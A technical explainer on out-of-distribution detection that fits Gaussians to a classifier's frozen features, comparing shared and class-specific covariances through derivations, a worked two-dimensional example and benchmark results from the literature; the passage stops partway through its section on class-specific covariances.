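# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with Gaussians fitted to frozen deep features: shared or class-specific covariances

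## How Gaussians fitted to a network's features detect unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs from a source or class that a machine learning model's training data did not cover. Inputs that the training data did cover are in-distribution. One widely used family of OOD detectors works with an existing classifier, which turns each input into a vector of numbers called features. The detector models the feature vectors of each class with a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, and flags any input whose vector lies far from every class. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) proposed this for neural networks, and new variants are still appearing. The detector in *MM++* (2026) starts from the same kind of class means and covariance, while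 *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) fits a single Gaussian to a pretrained network's features and uses no class labels.

Each class's Gaussian has a covariance matrix, which describes how much the feature vectors vary in each direction. All classes can share one matrix, as in linear discriminant analysis (LDA), or each class can have its own, as in quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA). One option can flag an input as unfamiliar when the other does not, and researchers disagree about which to use.

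### Why a classifier needs a separate detector

A classifier assigns every input one label from a fixed list. This rests on the premise that test data come from the same distribution as the training data, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In practice they often do not. A network that has learned ten categories such as airplane, bird and truck will still assign one of those ten to a picture of an apple.

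A network's confidence often stays high on unfamiliar inputs because of how it is calculated. The last layer computes one score per class, each a linear function of the features. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so the outputs sum to one and depend only on the differences between scores. With two classes, scores of 12 and 4 give the first class a probability of 99.97%, and so do scores of 2 and −6. As Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) point out in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, softmax therefore ranks the outputs against each other and gives no absolute measure of confidence. Since the scores are linear, confidence can also rise as a feature vector moves away from the boundary between two classes, into a region with no training examples. Lee and colleagues gave this as their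 reason for measuring familiarity in the feature space instead.

Low confidence is also hard to interpret, because a familiar input can be ambiguous. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) built a set of handwritten digits, many of which a reader could take for more than one number, and used pictures of clothing as the OOD data. They measured softmax entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability evenly over the labels. It was correctly high for the ambiguous digits, but it could take almost any value for the clothing. A threshold on entropy would therefore reject ambiguous digits and accept some of the clothing. The density of the feature vectors separated digits from clothing, at least in a network whose training kept distances in feature space meaningful.

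The usual remedy is to add a second component, a detector. As *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, describes it, the detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. The system can then hand the case to a person, switch to a safe state or decline to answer. Some detectors require changes to the network's training. Others, called post-hoc, work on a finished network. One practical reason these dominate, according to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), is that the best networks have learned from very large datasets, some of them not public, and most users cannot repeat that training.

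### One pass over the training data

Frozen features are the vectors that a trained network, left unchanged, outputs just before its final classification layer. Some papers call them "penultimate-layer" or "pre-logit" features. The vectors can be long, with 1,024 numbers per image in the SwinV2-B image network that Müller and Hein study. Lee and colleagues combined scores from several layers. Most later work has used only the last feature layer, though *MM++* again uses several.

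Because this method leaves the network unchanged, it can't correct feature collapse, in which the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same place as a familiar class. No Gaussian fitted afterwards can separate the two. In the experiment with digits and clothing, Mukhoti and colleagues saw the densities overlap in this way with two older network designs, LeNet and VGG-16.

Write $z = f(x)$ for the feature vector of input $x$, with $d$ entries. Let $N_c$ be the number of training examples in class $c$, and $N$ the number in all $C$ classes together. The mean and covariance of each class are

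$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top .$$

The second formula gives the class-specific covariance. The shared covariance, which many papers call "tied" or "pooled", is the average of the class covariances, weighted by the number of examples in each class:

$$\Sigma = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{N_c}{N}\,\Sigma_c .$$

This average uses each vector's deviation from the mean of its own class, so it measures the spread within classes and not the gaps between them. A single Gaussian fitted without labels also covers those gaps, so it is much wider.

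Fitting takes one pass through the training set and no optimisation. For each class, a program can keep a count, a running sum of the vectors and a running sum of their products $zz^\top$, then compute every mean and covariance at the end. Modelling each class's vectors as one Gaussian is called Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA), whether the covariance is shared or class-specific. Both versions also need to invert their covariance matrices, which requires enough data per class or a correction for having too little.

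### Where the two versions part

The log density of a Gaussian has three terms. For class $c$ with its own covariance,

$$\log p(z\mid c) = -\tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi \;-\; \tfrac12\log|\Sigma_c| \;-\; \tfrac12\,D_c(z), \qquad D_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

The first term is a constant. $D_c(z)$ is the Mahalanobis distance, here always in its squared form. One can compute it by rotating the axes to line up with the directions in which the class spreads, squaring the deviation from the mean along each axis, dividing by the variance along that axis and adding up the results. A deviation of 2 therefore adds more to the distance along an axis where the class hardly varies than along one where it varies widely. With the shared covariance, $\Sigma$ replaces $\Sigma_c$, so the axes and variances are the same for every class.

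The middle term is the log-determinant term. The determinant $|\Sigma_c|$ is the product of the variances along those same axes, so it grows with the volume that the class occupies. Because every density must integrate to one, a class that spreads over a large volume has a lower density at each point, and this term subtracts the amount needed to account for that.

To classify an input, GDA compares $\log p(z\mid c) + \log \pi_c$ across classes, where $\pi_c = N_c/N$ is the share of class $c$ in the training data. Ghojogh and Crowley (2019), in *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, work through the comparison for both versions. Under a shared covariance, the log-determinant term is the same for classes $a$ and $b$, and so is the quadratic part of the distance, $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$. Both cancel in the difference, which leaves

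$$(\mu_a-\mu_b)^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;-\; \tfrac12\mu_a^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_a \;+\; \tfrac12\mu_b^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_b \;+\; \log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}.$$

This is linear in $z$. The boundary, where the expression equals zero, is a line in two dimensions and a flat hyperplane in more, which is where LDA gets its name. (A softmax layer has the same linear form, and Lee and colleagues built their argument for sharing on that fact.)

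With class-specific covariances nothing cancels except the constant. The difference becomes

$$-\tfrac12 z^\top(\Sigma_a^{-1}-\Sigma_b^{-1})z \;+\; (\Sigma_a^{-1}\mu_a-\Sigma_b^{-1}\mu_b)^\top z \;-\; \tfrac12\left(\mu_a^\top\Sigma_a^{-1}\mu_a-\mu_b^\top\Sigma_b^{-1}\mu_b\right) \;-\; \tfrac12\log\frac{|\Sigma_a|}{|\Sigma_b|} \;+\; \log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b},$$

and the boundary is a quadratic surface such as an ellipse or a hyperbola. If the two covariances happen to be equal, the formula reduces to the linear one. An extreme case in *StatPatternRecognition*, a description of statistical software for particle physics, shows what the extra terms can do. Two classes have the same centre, but one is more spread out than the other. A linear boundary is useless here, since no line separates a small cloud from a larger one around it, while the quadratic boundary can wrap around the compact class.

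With a shared covariance, only the boundary between two known classes is linear, because the quadratic terms cancel when one class's log-density is subtracted from another's. An OOD detector instead measures how far $z$ is from the classes, so its score keeps the quadratic term whether the covariance is shared or class-specific. In both cases, the region the detector accepts around each class mean is an ellipsoid. These ellipsoids all have the same size, shape and orientation under a shared covariance, but can differ by class under class-specific covariances.

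### Two ways to turn the Gaussians into a score

Lee and colleagues scored an input by its distance to the nearest class,

$$s_{\text{near}}(z) = \min_c D_c(z),$$

and flagged it when that distance was too large. (They wrote the score with a minus sign, so that high values meant familiar inputs.) Mukhoti and colleagues instead used the density of the whole mixture of classes,

$$\log q(z) = \log\sum_{c=1}^{C}\pi_c\,p(z\mid c),$$

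and treated low values as a sign of unfamiliarity.

The score and the covariance can be chosen separately. Lee and colleagues paired nearest-class distance with a shared covariance, and Mukhoti and colleagues paired mixture density with class-specific ones. *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) starts from a mixture density with a shared covariance. When two detectors differ in both respects, a reader cannot tell from comparing them which difference mattered.

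When the classes share a covariance and are equal in size, the two scores usually rank inputs in nearly the same order. The log-determinant term is then the same for every class, so it can be absorbed into the threshold, and the nearest class usually contributes almost all of the sum. The scores diverge when several classes are about equally close. With equal weights, summing over all $C$ classes can raise the log density above the nearest class's own contribution by at most $\log C$, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025) analyse this difference for a closely related score in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*. They consider it an advantage of summing, which pools the evidence from several plausible classes, while the nearest-class rule picks one of them arbitrarily.

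When the classes have different covariances, the scores differ in a second way, because the mixture density includes the log-determinant term and the distance alone does not. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the distance is no longer adequate by itself and that one should use the full log-likelihood. That is right for estimating density. The distance instead measures how unusual $z$ would be for a member of class $c$, and it treats compact and diffuse classes alike.

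### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the features have two entries and there are two classes with equal numbers of training examples. Class A is compact, with mean (0, 0) and variance 0.25 in each direction. Class B is diffuse, with mean (6, 0) and variance 4 in each direction. The shared variance is the average, 2.125. The threshold is 5.99, the 95% point of the chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. If a class is Gaussian and the detector has the right covariance for it, 95% of its members lie within that distance of the mean.

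| Point | Shared: distance to A | Shared: distance to B | Verdict | Class-specific: distance to A | Class-specific: distance to B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | 1.88 | 30.12 | accept | 16 | 16 | reject |
| (6, 4) | 24.47 | 7.53 | reject | 208 | 4 | accept |

The point (−2, 0) lies four standard deviations from the centre of class A, where almost no member of A would fall, but the detector accepts it because the shared covariance overstates A's spread. The point (6, 4) lies two standard deviations from the centre of B, which is common for a member of B, but the detector rejects it because the shared covariance understates B's spread. If both classes are truly Gaussian, the shared version at this threshold rejects practically no members of A and about one in six members of B, while the class-specific version rejects at most 5% of each.

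The shared version also depends on how common each class is. With nine examples of A for every one of B, the shared variance would fall to 0.625. The point (−2, 0) would then score 6.4 and fail the test, although neither class had changed.

The same point, (−2, 0), shows what the log-determinant term does. With class-specific covariances it is at distance 16 from both classes, so distance alone doesn't determine which class is the more likely source. The determinants are 0.0625 for A and 16 for B. The density formula divides by their square roots, 0.25 and 4, so the density at (−2, 0) is 16 times higher under A than under B. Including the term enlarges the region that QDA assigns to A from a circle of radius 1.6 around (−0.4, 0), with (−2, 0) exactly on its edge, to a circle of radius 2.01 with the same center. The LDA boundary would be the straight line where the first coordinate equals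 3.

The term can change which of two points a detector ranks as more familiar. The point (−1.25, 0) has a class-specific distance of 6.25 to A, just over the threshold, and (6, 4) has a distance of 4 to B, well under it. The nearest-class score therefore rates (6, 4) as more familiar. But the mixture density is about five times higher at (−1.25, 0) than at (6, 4), because A's members are packed so tightly that even its outskirts are denser than much of B. Two detectors with the same means and class-specific covariances can therefore disagree if one uses distance and the other density.

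### How researchers measure detection

Real features are not exactly Gaussian, so in practice researchers choose the threshold from in-distribution data rather than from the chi-square table, typically so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at that threshold, and lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random OOD input is scored as more unfamiliar than a random in-distribution one, so 50% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

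AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. In 2018, Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on pictures of house numbers. Their plain nearest-class score had a high AUROC, 93.92%, but still accepted 45.49% of the house numbers at the 95% threshold. The highest softmax probability did worse on both measures, with an AUROC of 89.88% and an FPR95 of 67.53%. Papers also differ in which group they count as "positive", so their FPR95 values may not be comparable. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones.

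Near-OOD data closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD data plainly do not. The image datasets that recur in this literature are these, with the roles that Zhang and colleagues assign, except for LSUN, which they do not use:

| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs in 10 classes | training data; near OOD for CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs in 100 classes, from the same source | training data; near OOD for CIFAR-10 |
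| ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes | training data |
| Tiny ImageNet | reduced ImageNet photographs in 200 classes | near OOD for CIFAR |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | far OOD for CIFAR |
| SVHN | photographed house numbers | far OOD for CIFAR |
| Places365 | indoor and outdoor scenes | far OOD for CIFAR |
| LSUN | scenes | OOD for CIFAR in older papers |
| Textures | surface patterns | far OOD for CIFAR and ImageNet |
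| SSB-hard | 49,000 images in 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K | near OOD for ImageNet |
| NINCO | 5,879 images selected by hand | near OOD for ImageNet |
| iNaturalist | photographs of plants and animals | far OOD for ImageNet |
| OpenImage-O | a selection from the Open Images collection | far OOD for ImageNet |

Image content determines which OOD datasets count as near or far for CIFAR. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD datasets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them, and lower scores on the near group partly result from this choice. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) uses the same grouping. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, instead places iNaturalist and OpenImage-O among the near datasets, so two papers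 that each report an average for near OOD on ImageNet may have averaged over different datasets.

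## The case for one shared covariance

Lee and colleagues chose a shared covariance because it gives class scores that are linear in the features, like those of a softmax layer. They inferred that the features of a trained softmax classifier may follow class Gaussians that share a covariance. Estimating one shared matrix also takes far less data than estimating one per class.

### From Gaussians to a softmax layer

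Suppose that the features of each class really do follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ common to all classes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $c$ given the feature vector $z$ is

$$P(c\mid z)=\frac{\pi_c\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 D_c(z)\right)}{\sum_{c'}\pi_{c'}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 D_{c'}(z)\right)}.$$

The constant in front of each Gaussian has already cancelled, and the quadratic part of the distance, $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$, cancels as it did in the LDA comparison above. What remains is

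$$P(c\mid z)=\frac{\exp(w_c^\top z+b_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(w_{c'}^\top z+b_{c'})},\qquad w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\qquad b_c=-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\pi_c .$$

This is a softmax layer with weights $w_c$ and biases $b_c$. In the two-dimensional example above, where the shared variance is 2.125, class A has weights (0, 0) and class B has weights (2.82, 0). B's bias is 8.47 lower than A's, so the two scores are equal at the LDA boundary, where the first coordinate is 3. With class-specific covariances the quadratic term remains, so no layer linear in $z$ can reproduce the result.

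Lee and colleagues concluded from this equivalence only that the features "might also follow" class-conditional Gaussians. They estimated the means and the covariance from the training features, as described earlier, rather than deriving them from the network's weights. They then tested how well the fitted model classified inputs and detected out-of-distribution ones.

### What a softmax layer leaves open

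The derivation runs from Gaussians to a softmax, and the reverse does not follow. Take any non-negative function $h(z)$ and let the classes have the densities

$$p(z\mid c)=\frac{h(z)\exp(w_c^\top z)}{Z_c},\qquad Z_c=\int h(z)\exp(w_c^\top z)\,dz ,$$

provided the integrals are finite. In Bayes' rule $h(z)$ cancels, and the result is again a softmax, with weights $w_c$ and biases $\log\pi_c-\log Z_c$. The Gaussian case is the one where $h(z)=\exp(-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z)$.

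Other choices of $h$ give classes that are not Gaussian and differ in spread. For example, a feature that is never negative, like those of a standard ResNet, might follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 in class A and mean 3 in class B. If the classes are equally common, a softmax with weights −1 and −1/3 and biases 0 and −log 3 gives the exact class probabilities. But the variances are 1 and 9, and both distributions are heavily skewed. In this family of densities, the covariance of a class is the matrix of second derivatives of $\log Z$ at $w_c$, which generally changes from class to class. The covariance is constant for all possible weights only when $h$ has the Gaussian form.

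OOD detection depends on how common or rare a feature vector is overall, but a softmax layer, even a perfectly accurate one, does not constrain the overall feature distribution $p(z)$. Given a softmax $P(c\mid z)$ and any $p(z)$, one can set $p(z\mid c)=p(z)P(c\mid z)/\pi_c$, where $\pi_c$ is the average of $P(c\mid z)$ under $p(z)$. These class densities reproduce the softmax exactly.

The case for Gaussian features with the same covariance in every class therefore has to rest on measurements. Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance and found that this matched the accuracy of the softmax layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They noted that a generative classifier trained from scratch usually does much worse. The result shows that the fitted boundaries are sensible, but it is weak evidence about the shape of the classes, because many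 different boundaries classify almost every image correctly when clusters are far apart. They also found that the Mahalanobis score detected Tiny ImageNet pictures better than Euclidean distance to the class means, which is evidence for using a covariance but doesn't show that the classes should share one.

In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), Kamoi and Kobayashi call the shared covariance an implausible assumption. A softmax layer distinguishes classes largely by angle, so each class tends to stretch outwards from the origin in its own direction. When they trained a digit classifier with two final features and plotted those features, the classes formed rays, which ellipses of the same shape and orientation described badly.

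Their explanation for why the detector nevertheless works comes from taking it apart, with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the OOD data:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nearest class, shared covariance | 93.92% |
| The same, without the 9 directions of greatest variance | 94.05% |
| The same, with only those 9 directions | 88.09% |
| One Gaussian for all the data, no class labels | 93.92% |
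| Euclidean distance from the overall mean | 89.33% |

Discarding the nine directions in which the features vary most did not hurt the detector, and neither did discarding the labels. Yet a classifier using only those nine directions reached 94.1% accuracy, as good as with all 512, while one using the other 503 reached only 20.5%. On this test, then, the detector's score relied mostly on information that the classifier hardly uses, so an argument from the softmax layer cannot explain why the detector succeeded.

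House numbers are far-OOD data, and the pattern can differ for near-OOD data. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) took a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested it on CIFAR-10. They found that the 120 directions of greatest variance separated the two datasets, while the remaining directions mostly obscured the difference.

### One matrix from all the data

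A shared covariance needs fewer images per class and less storage than class-specific ones, whether or not the features are Gaussian. A CIFAR-100 network of the kind that Lee and colleagues used outputs 512 features and has 500 training images per class. After subtracting the class mean, 500 vectors span at most 499 directions, so each class covariance is singular. It has no inverse, which leaves the class-specific distance undefined without some correction. A shared covariance is estimated from all 50,000 images. Ahuja and colleagues, who criticise the shared-covariance assumption, concede that pooling has the advantage of multiplying the sample by the number of classes. A shared covariance also takes less space, since a symmetric 512 × 512 matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, while 100 class covariances have about 13 million.

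Even a shared covariance matrix may have too little data for a good estimate. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies the method to short user requests, with 768 features. Ten examples of each of 150 request types give 1,500 vectors for estimating the shared matrix, and the uncorrected estimate was competitive in that setting. Five examples of each type would give 750 vectors, fewer than the number of features. In the five-example setting, shrinkage and similar corrections, which pull a noisy covariance estimate towards a more stable one, improved detection on every dataset.

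Adding a class later is cheap too. Lee and colleagues compute the new class's mean $\mu_{C+1}$ and covariance $\Sigma_{C+1}$, then update the shared matrix:

$$\Sigma\leftarrow\frac{C}{C+1}\,\Sigma+\frac{1}{C+1}\,\Sigma_{C+1}.$$

The network needs no retraining. If the new class has only a handful of examples its own covariance is unreliable, but with a hundred existing classes it contributes less than 1% of the shared one. One could even leave $\Sigma$ alone and store only the mean. (The update weights every class equally, so it agrees with the original estimate only if the classes are the same size, and it slightly changes the distances to all the old classes.)

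They tested this by training a ResNet on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and adding the rest one at a time. They plotted accuracy on old classes against accuracy on new ones and measured the area under the curve. The Mahalanobis classifier scored 40.0%, against 32.7% for a softmax layer retrained on a small memory of old examples and 32.9% for Euclidean distance to the class means. When they started with all of CIFAR-100 and added 100 ImageNet classes, the scores were 22.1%, 15.6% and 17.1%, respectively. They did not include class-specific covariances in the comparison.

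### How much of the 2018 result came from the Gaussians

The detector that made the method well known had two further parts. The first, input perturbation, changes the image slightly before scoring it. The program finds the nearest class $\hat c$, computes how the distance to it depends on each pixel, and moves every pixel by a small step $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces the distance:

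$$\hat x = x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x D_{\hat c}(f(x))\right).$$

This step is an adversarial attack in reverse, making the image look more familiar. For small $\varepsilon$, it reduces the distance by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so it helps if that sum tends to be larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. The step requires an extra backward pass through the network for each image.

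The second part, the layer ensemble, repeats the procedure at the end of each block of the network. It averages the features over the positions in the image, fits class means and a shared covariance, and computes a nearest-class score $M_\ell$. The final score is a weighted sum $\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell M_\ell$, with weights from a logistic regression trained to tell in-distribution from OOD images.

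Lee and colleagues measured each part's contribution, again with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the OOD data. They reported the true negative rate (100% minus FPR95), which is the share of OOD images rejected. ODIN, the leading detector at the time, rescales the softmax and perturbs the input to raise the softmax score.

| Detector | True negative rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 32.5% | 89.9% |
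| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Gaussian score alone | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| Gaussian score with input perturbation | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Gaussian score with several layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian score with both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain Gaussian score rejected 22 percentage points more of the house numbers than the softmax did, but 32 points fewer than ODIN. ODIN also perturbs its inputs, so the perturbed Gaussian score is the closer comparison, and it beat ODIN by less than six points. Either addition to the Gaussian score contributed more than the switch from softmax to Gaussians. Every Gaussian score in the experiment used a shared covariance, so the experiment can't show whether sharing helped.

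Lee and colleagues also tuned the additions, but not the plain score, using some out-of-distribution images. They chose $\varepsilon$ and the layer weights with a validation set of 1,000 images from each pair of datasets, so the detector for house numbers was tuned partly on house numbers. Because such images may be unavailable in practice, they repeated the tuning with adversarially altered training-type images in their place. On the same test, the full method then fell from 96.4% to 75.8%, and ODIN from 86.6% to 40.3%. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the full method fell from 91.9% to 41.9%, but with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 it fell only from 90.8% to 89.6%.

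### What later researchers kept

Others dropped the layer weights mainly, by their own account, because fitting them requires OOD examples. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) rejects the weighted ensemble because it "requires explicit OOD data", and tests the last feature layer alone and an unweighted sum of layers. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) also uses a single layer but keeps the perturbation, with the best setting for each pair of datasets. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) uses neither the weighted ensemble nor the perturbation. With a large pretrained vision transformer, the plain score reached an AUROC of 96% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where the previous best was about 85%. The softmax probability reached 92% on the same network, so most of the gain came from the features.

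"Mahalanobis" now usually means the plain score, computed on the last feature layer with a shared covariance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) and *MahaVar* (2026) both define it that way. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) implements the plain score and the ensemble separately and learns the ensemble's weights using perturbed images in place of OOD data.

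How the ensemble compares with the plain score depends heavily on the kind of image. Zhang and colleagues found the ensemble worse on all four of their benchmarks. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, its near-OOD AUROC was 60.4%, against 84.2% for the plain score. The ensemble did better on medical images, averaging 91.8% against the plain score's 63.2% on one set of near-OOD tests in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical benchmark.

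Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, found both patterns in one study. Averaged over three medical tasks, the ensemble reached 98.4% and the plain score 83.5%, but on ImageNet-1K they reached 54.4% and 89.8%. The learned weights favoured early layers for some medical data and late ones for ImageNet, and they changed with the OOD dataset used for tuning even when the training data stayed the same. (Their 89.8% is itself far above the 55.4% for near OOD and 74.3% for far OOD that Zhang and colleagues reported for the plain score with the same architecture, a ResNet-50. Differently trained weights are the likeliest cause.)

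So the early layers did contain useful information, at least for some kinds of shift, but the method combined them poorly. Two detectors from 2026 use several layers again, without OOD data, and both keep the shared covariance. *MM++* joins the features of selected layers into one long vector and fits a single shared covariance with shrinkage. Unlike a sum of separate layer scores, this joint matrix captures how layers vary together, so the detector can flag an input whose features are ordinary at each layer but occur in a combination that no class exhibits. Krumpl and colleagues also join the layers, then keep the 512 directions of greatest variance and measure the nearest-class distance there. They multiply this distance by the squared length of the part of the vector outside those directions. Their detector averaged an AUROC of 93.9% across natural, medical and industrial images, compared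 with 86.5% for the plain score and 89.0% for the old ensemble.

### Summing over the classes

Even if the features are exactly Gaussian with a shared covariance, the distance to the nearest class only approximates the mixture density described earlier. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, replace the minimum with a sum. Their score, GEM (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement), is

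$$\mathrm{GEM}(z)=\log\sum_{c=1}^{C}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 D_c(z)\right).$$

If the classes are Gaussian, share $\Sigma$ and are equally common, the density of the features is

$$q(z)=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{GEM}(z))}{C\beta},\qquad \beta=\sqrt{(2\pi)^d|\Sigma|}.$$

Rejecting inputs with density below $\lambda$ is then the same as rejecting those with GEM below $\log(C\beta\lambda)$. Under these assumptions, GEM is therefore guaranteed to make the same decisions as a detector that uses the true density. If the classes differ in size, the result still holds when each term is weighted by $\pi_c$.

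Morteza and Li contrast GEM with the energy score, an earlier detector that applies the same log-sum-exp to the network's own class scores. Their example uses one feature and two classes with means 2 and −2 and variance 1. A softmax layer with weights 2 and −2 and equal biases of −2 gives the same class probabilities as the Gaussian model, but its scores lack the term $-\tfrac12 z^2$, which cancelled in the derivation above. The log-sum-exp of these scores is about 2 at $z=2$, the centre of a class, and 18 at $z=10$, far from all the data, although a higher score is supposed to mean a more familiar input. GEM tracks the density and falls from about 0 to −32 between the same two points.

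In practice GEM and the nearest-class score are almost indistinguishable, as one would expect from two scores that can differ by no more than $\log C$. Morteza and Li averaged over six OOD datasets:

| Training data | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest class | 36.96% | 93.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | GEM | 37.21% | 93.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | Nearest class | 57.01% | 82.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | GEM | 57.03% | 82.67% |

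The paper's headline improvement, 16.57 points of FPR95 on CIFAR-100, is over the energy score, and the nearest-class score achieves it too.

Morteza and Li also prove bounds on how far GEM separates familiar from OOD data, assuming that the OOD features are Gaussian too, with the same covariance. The average of $\exp(\mathrm{GEM})$ over OOD data shrinks towards zero as the OOD mean moves away from every class, and the difference between the familiar and OOD averages shrinks to zero as the means come together. These results concern averages and do not bound the error rate. The averages are also tiny in high dimensions. For a Gaussian class, the mean of $\exp(-\tfrac12 D_c)$ is $2^{-d/2}$, or about $10^{-77}$ for 512 features. The paper's simulations are more informative. The false positive rate rose as features or classes were added with the distance between the means held fixed.

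The main guarantee supports summing over classes but does not favor a shared covariance over class-specific ones. If each class is Gaussian with its own covariance, the class-specific mixture density that Mukhoti and colleagues use in deep deterministic uncertainty also equals the true density.

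## The case for a separate covariance for each class

If each class's features are roughly Gaussian, the case for separate covariances depends on how much the classes differ in spread. A shared matrix fits both compact and diffuse classes poorly, as the two-dimensional example showed. Researchers who favour class-specific covariances argue that trained networks produce classes that differ in shape and size, and that the detector should model those differences.

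### What the clusters look like

Ahuja and colleagues trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and plotted the two class scores it gave each image. The two clusters had visibly different shapes. These were class scores and not frozen features, but the difference implies that the classes' feature covariances differed too. The last layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix $W$, which turns a class covariance $\Sigma_c$ into $W\Sigma_cW^\top$, so equal feature covariances would have produced equal score covariances.

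Three of the same researchers, Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), trained a network with only three features on the digits 0 to 3 so that they could plot the features in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*. One class spread mainly along a single axis, unlike the others. Both demonstrations use tiny networks and rely on visual inspection, so they show that classes don't always have equal covariances, but not how much the covariances differ in a network with hundreds of features.

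Their other argument is that the link between a softmax and Gaussians with equal covariances applies only to the features that feed the softmax. Lee and colleagues fitted a shared covariance at several depths, but the derivation gives no reason to expect equal covariances at the inner layers.

### Separate Gaussians in fewer dimensions

Ahuja and colleagues tried two replacements, a Gaussian with its own covariance for each class and a Gaussian mixture for each class. A mixture adds up several Gaussians, so it can follow a curved or split cluster. They fitted the mixtures iteratively with expectation-maximisation and chose the number of components with a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

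Both have many more parameters than a shared matrix but must be estimated from the same training images, so the researchers first reduced the number of features. They averaged neighbouring values in the large inner layers, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, and kept enough of them to retain 99.5% of the variance. This sometimes removed 90% of the dimensions. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Ndiour and colleagues found that the 512 features of the outermost layer they studied varied in only 85 independent directions, and that 29 held 99.5% of the variance. A 29 × 29 covariance has 435 distinct entries, few enough to estimate from 5,000 training images per class.

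For the comparison, Ahuja and colleagues used one network trained on MNIST digits, with clothing and handwritten letters as OOD data, and two trained on CIFAR-10, a ResNet and a DenseNet, with house numbers and LSUN scenes. Each network also faced adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to fool it. That makes nine tests at each of three layers. Besides AUROC they reported AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how few false alarms a detector raises as it catches more of its targets. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the proportions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the test. The average gains over a shared covariance, in percentage points, were these:

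| Layer | Separate Gaussians, AUPR | Separate Gaussians, AUROC | Gaussian mixtures, AUPR | Gaussian mixtures, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Middle | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Innermost | 12.1 | 9.0 | 10.1 | 8.1 |

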